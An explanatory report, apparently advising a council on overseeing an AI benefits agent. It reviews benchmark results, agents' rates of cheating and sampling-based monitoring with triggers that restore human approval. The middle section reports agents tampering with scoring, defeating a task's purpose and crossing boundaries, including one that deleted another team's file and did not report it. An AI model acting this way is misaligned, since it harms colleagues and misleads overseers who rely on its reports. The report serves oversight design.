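Failures differ in how much harm they do. In 2% of Claude Opus 5's failures, or about 0.7% of all its runs, the main fault was a change that went through but left the record wrong. Harmful actions are probably more common than that. In nearly all the other failures, the agent didn't recover from an error or an unsuccessful search, and agents that failed this way sometimes carried on as if the step had worked.

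A newer model isn't always better. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3% on one try, compared with 65.4% for GPT-5.4, so an upgrade could make a council's agent worse. Li and colleagues didn't test the models released in November 2026, which may do better. Every task also began with a request from a simulated user, so the scores don't measure whether an agent starts work only when it should.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests that kind of judgement in analytical work, where an agent has to go ahead, stop or take a different route. On tasks that called for a different route, 11 of 13 agents did not get all three tries right on any task, and the best did so on at most 11% of them. Agents repeated the same failures across tries, so taking the majority answer from several runs would have helped little.

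### Consistency and cheating

Much stronger models still get some easy questions wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the average for these five fell to 85.8%.

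Small differences between models on one try became large ones on all 16. Claude Opus 5.5's gap behind GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, grew from 6.6 to 29.4 percentage points. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one. An agent that succeeds on one case may therefore fail on a near copy. In its replays, the council can change the claimant's name, the layout of a payslip or the wording of the caseworker's note, and check that the agent still reaches the right decision. Payslips deserve particular attention because 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images.

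The study doesn't provide an error rate for casework, because the models had no tools or case records, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong while they were building the test. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so inconsistency alone isn't a reason to prefer a caseworker.

An agent can also produce a good record dishonestly. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its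 purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

A benefits agent judged by how many reviews it finishes could do something similar by closing reviews that still need work, so it shouldn't be able to edit the log, choose which cases staff check or mark its own results. The rates show that the choice of model matters a great deal, but they aren't forecasts for a council, whose tasks and incentives are different. The estimates are also rough. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

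### Monitoring after the gate has gone

Once the agent sends letters without approval, the council no longer has reviewers' decisions as evidence and has to replace them. Staff can find false alarms by checking a random sample of letters. To find missed actions, they also need to check a sample of payroll notices that led to no action, including those that never set off the trigger.

This sample has to be large. If staff check 200 such notices in a month and find no missed action, the upper limit on the rate of missed actions is still 1.5%. With 10,000 untouched notices a month, that could mean 150 missed actions. If staff found none in every monthly sample for a year, the limit would fall to about 13 a month, provided nothing important had changed. The council could also, in effect, continue the shadow runs by sending a random 5% of all notices to caseworkers, who would decide without seeing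 what the agent would do.

Complaints help find individual mistakes but are a poor measure of how many there are. *Missing data as data* points out that "no burglaries" is convincing if 99% of a city's residents say so, but much less convincing if only 10% have answered. If one in ten claimants who receive a wrong letter complains, three justified complaints suggest about 30 wrong letters. Reversals come with a delay, so the council should count them by the month of the original action and remember that recent months will look better than they are.

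The council should decide in advance which results will restore the gate. For letters, with invented figures, the limits might be:

```
staff check        100 letters a month, chosen at random
                   200 notices a month that led to no action

restore the gate   4 wrong letters in a month's sample
if there are       3 missed actions in a month's sample
                   10 upheld complaints in a month
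                   1 letter that reveals another person's details

or if              the model, instructions or rule changes
                   staff haven't checked the month's sample
```

The limit of four wrong letters is a compromise between detecting a high error rate quickly and restoring the gate unnecessarily. If the true error rate is 1%, the limit will restore the gate in about 2% of months. At 5%, it will restore the gate in the first month about 74% of the time, and at 10% it almost certainly will. A limit of two would detect a 5% error rate in the first month 96% of the time, but it would also restore the gate in about a quarter of months when the rate was only 1%. Disclosing someone's private details is serious enough that a single case should restore the gate.

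Software should restore the approval gate automatically, since a manager who depends on the agent may find reasons to wait. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, likewise accepts wider autonomy only with stronger gates, triggers for undoing changes, and better audit records. It offers this as a design rule, not a measured result.

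After staff have found and fixed the fault, the case that exposed it should go into the replay set. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* keeps such cases permanently unless a formal review updates or retires them, and doesn't let developers drop one just because a new version fails it. The agent then has to requalify for its permission on new cases.

If the council restores the approval requirement, staff will again have to review the agent's proposed actions, so the council should keep enough people trained to do this even after it moves most of its reviewers to other jobs.
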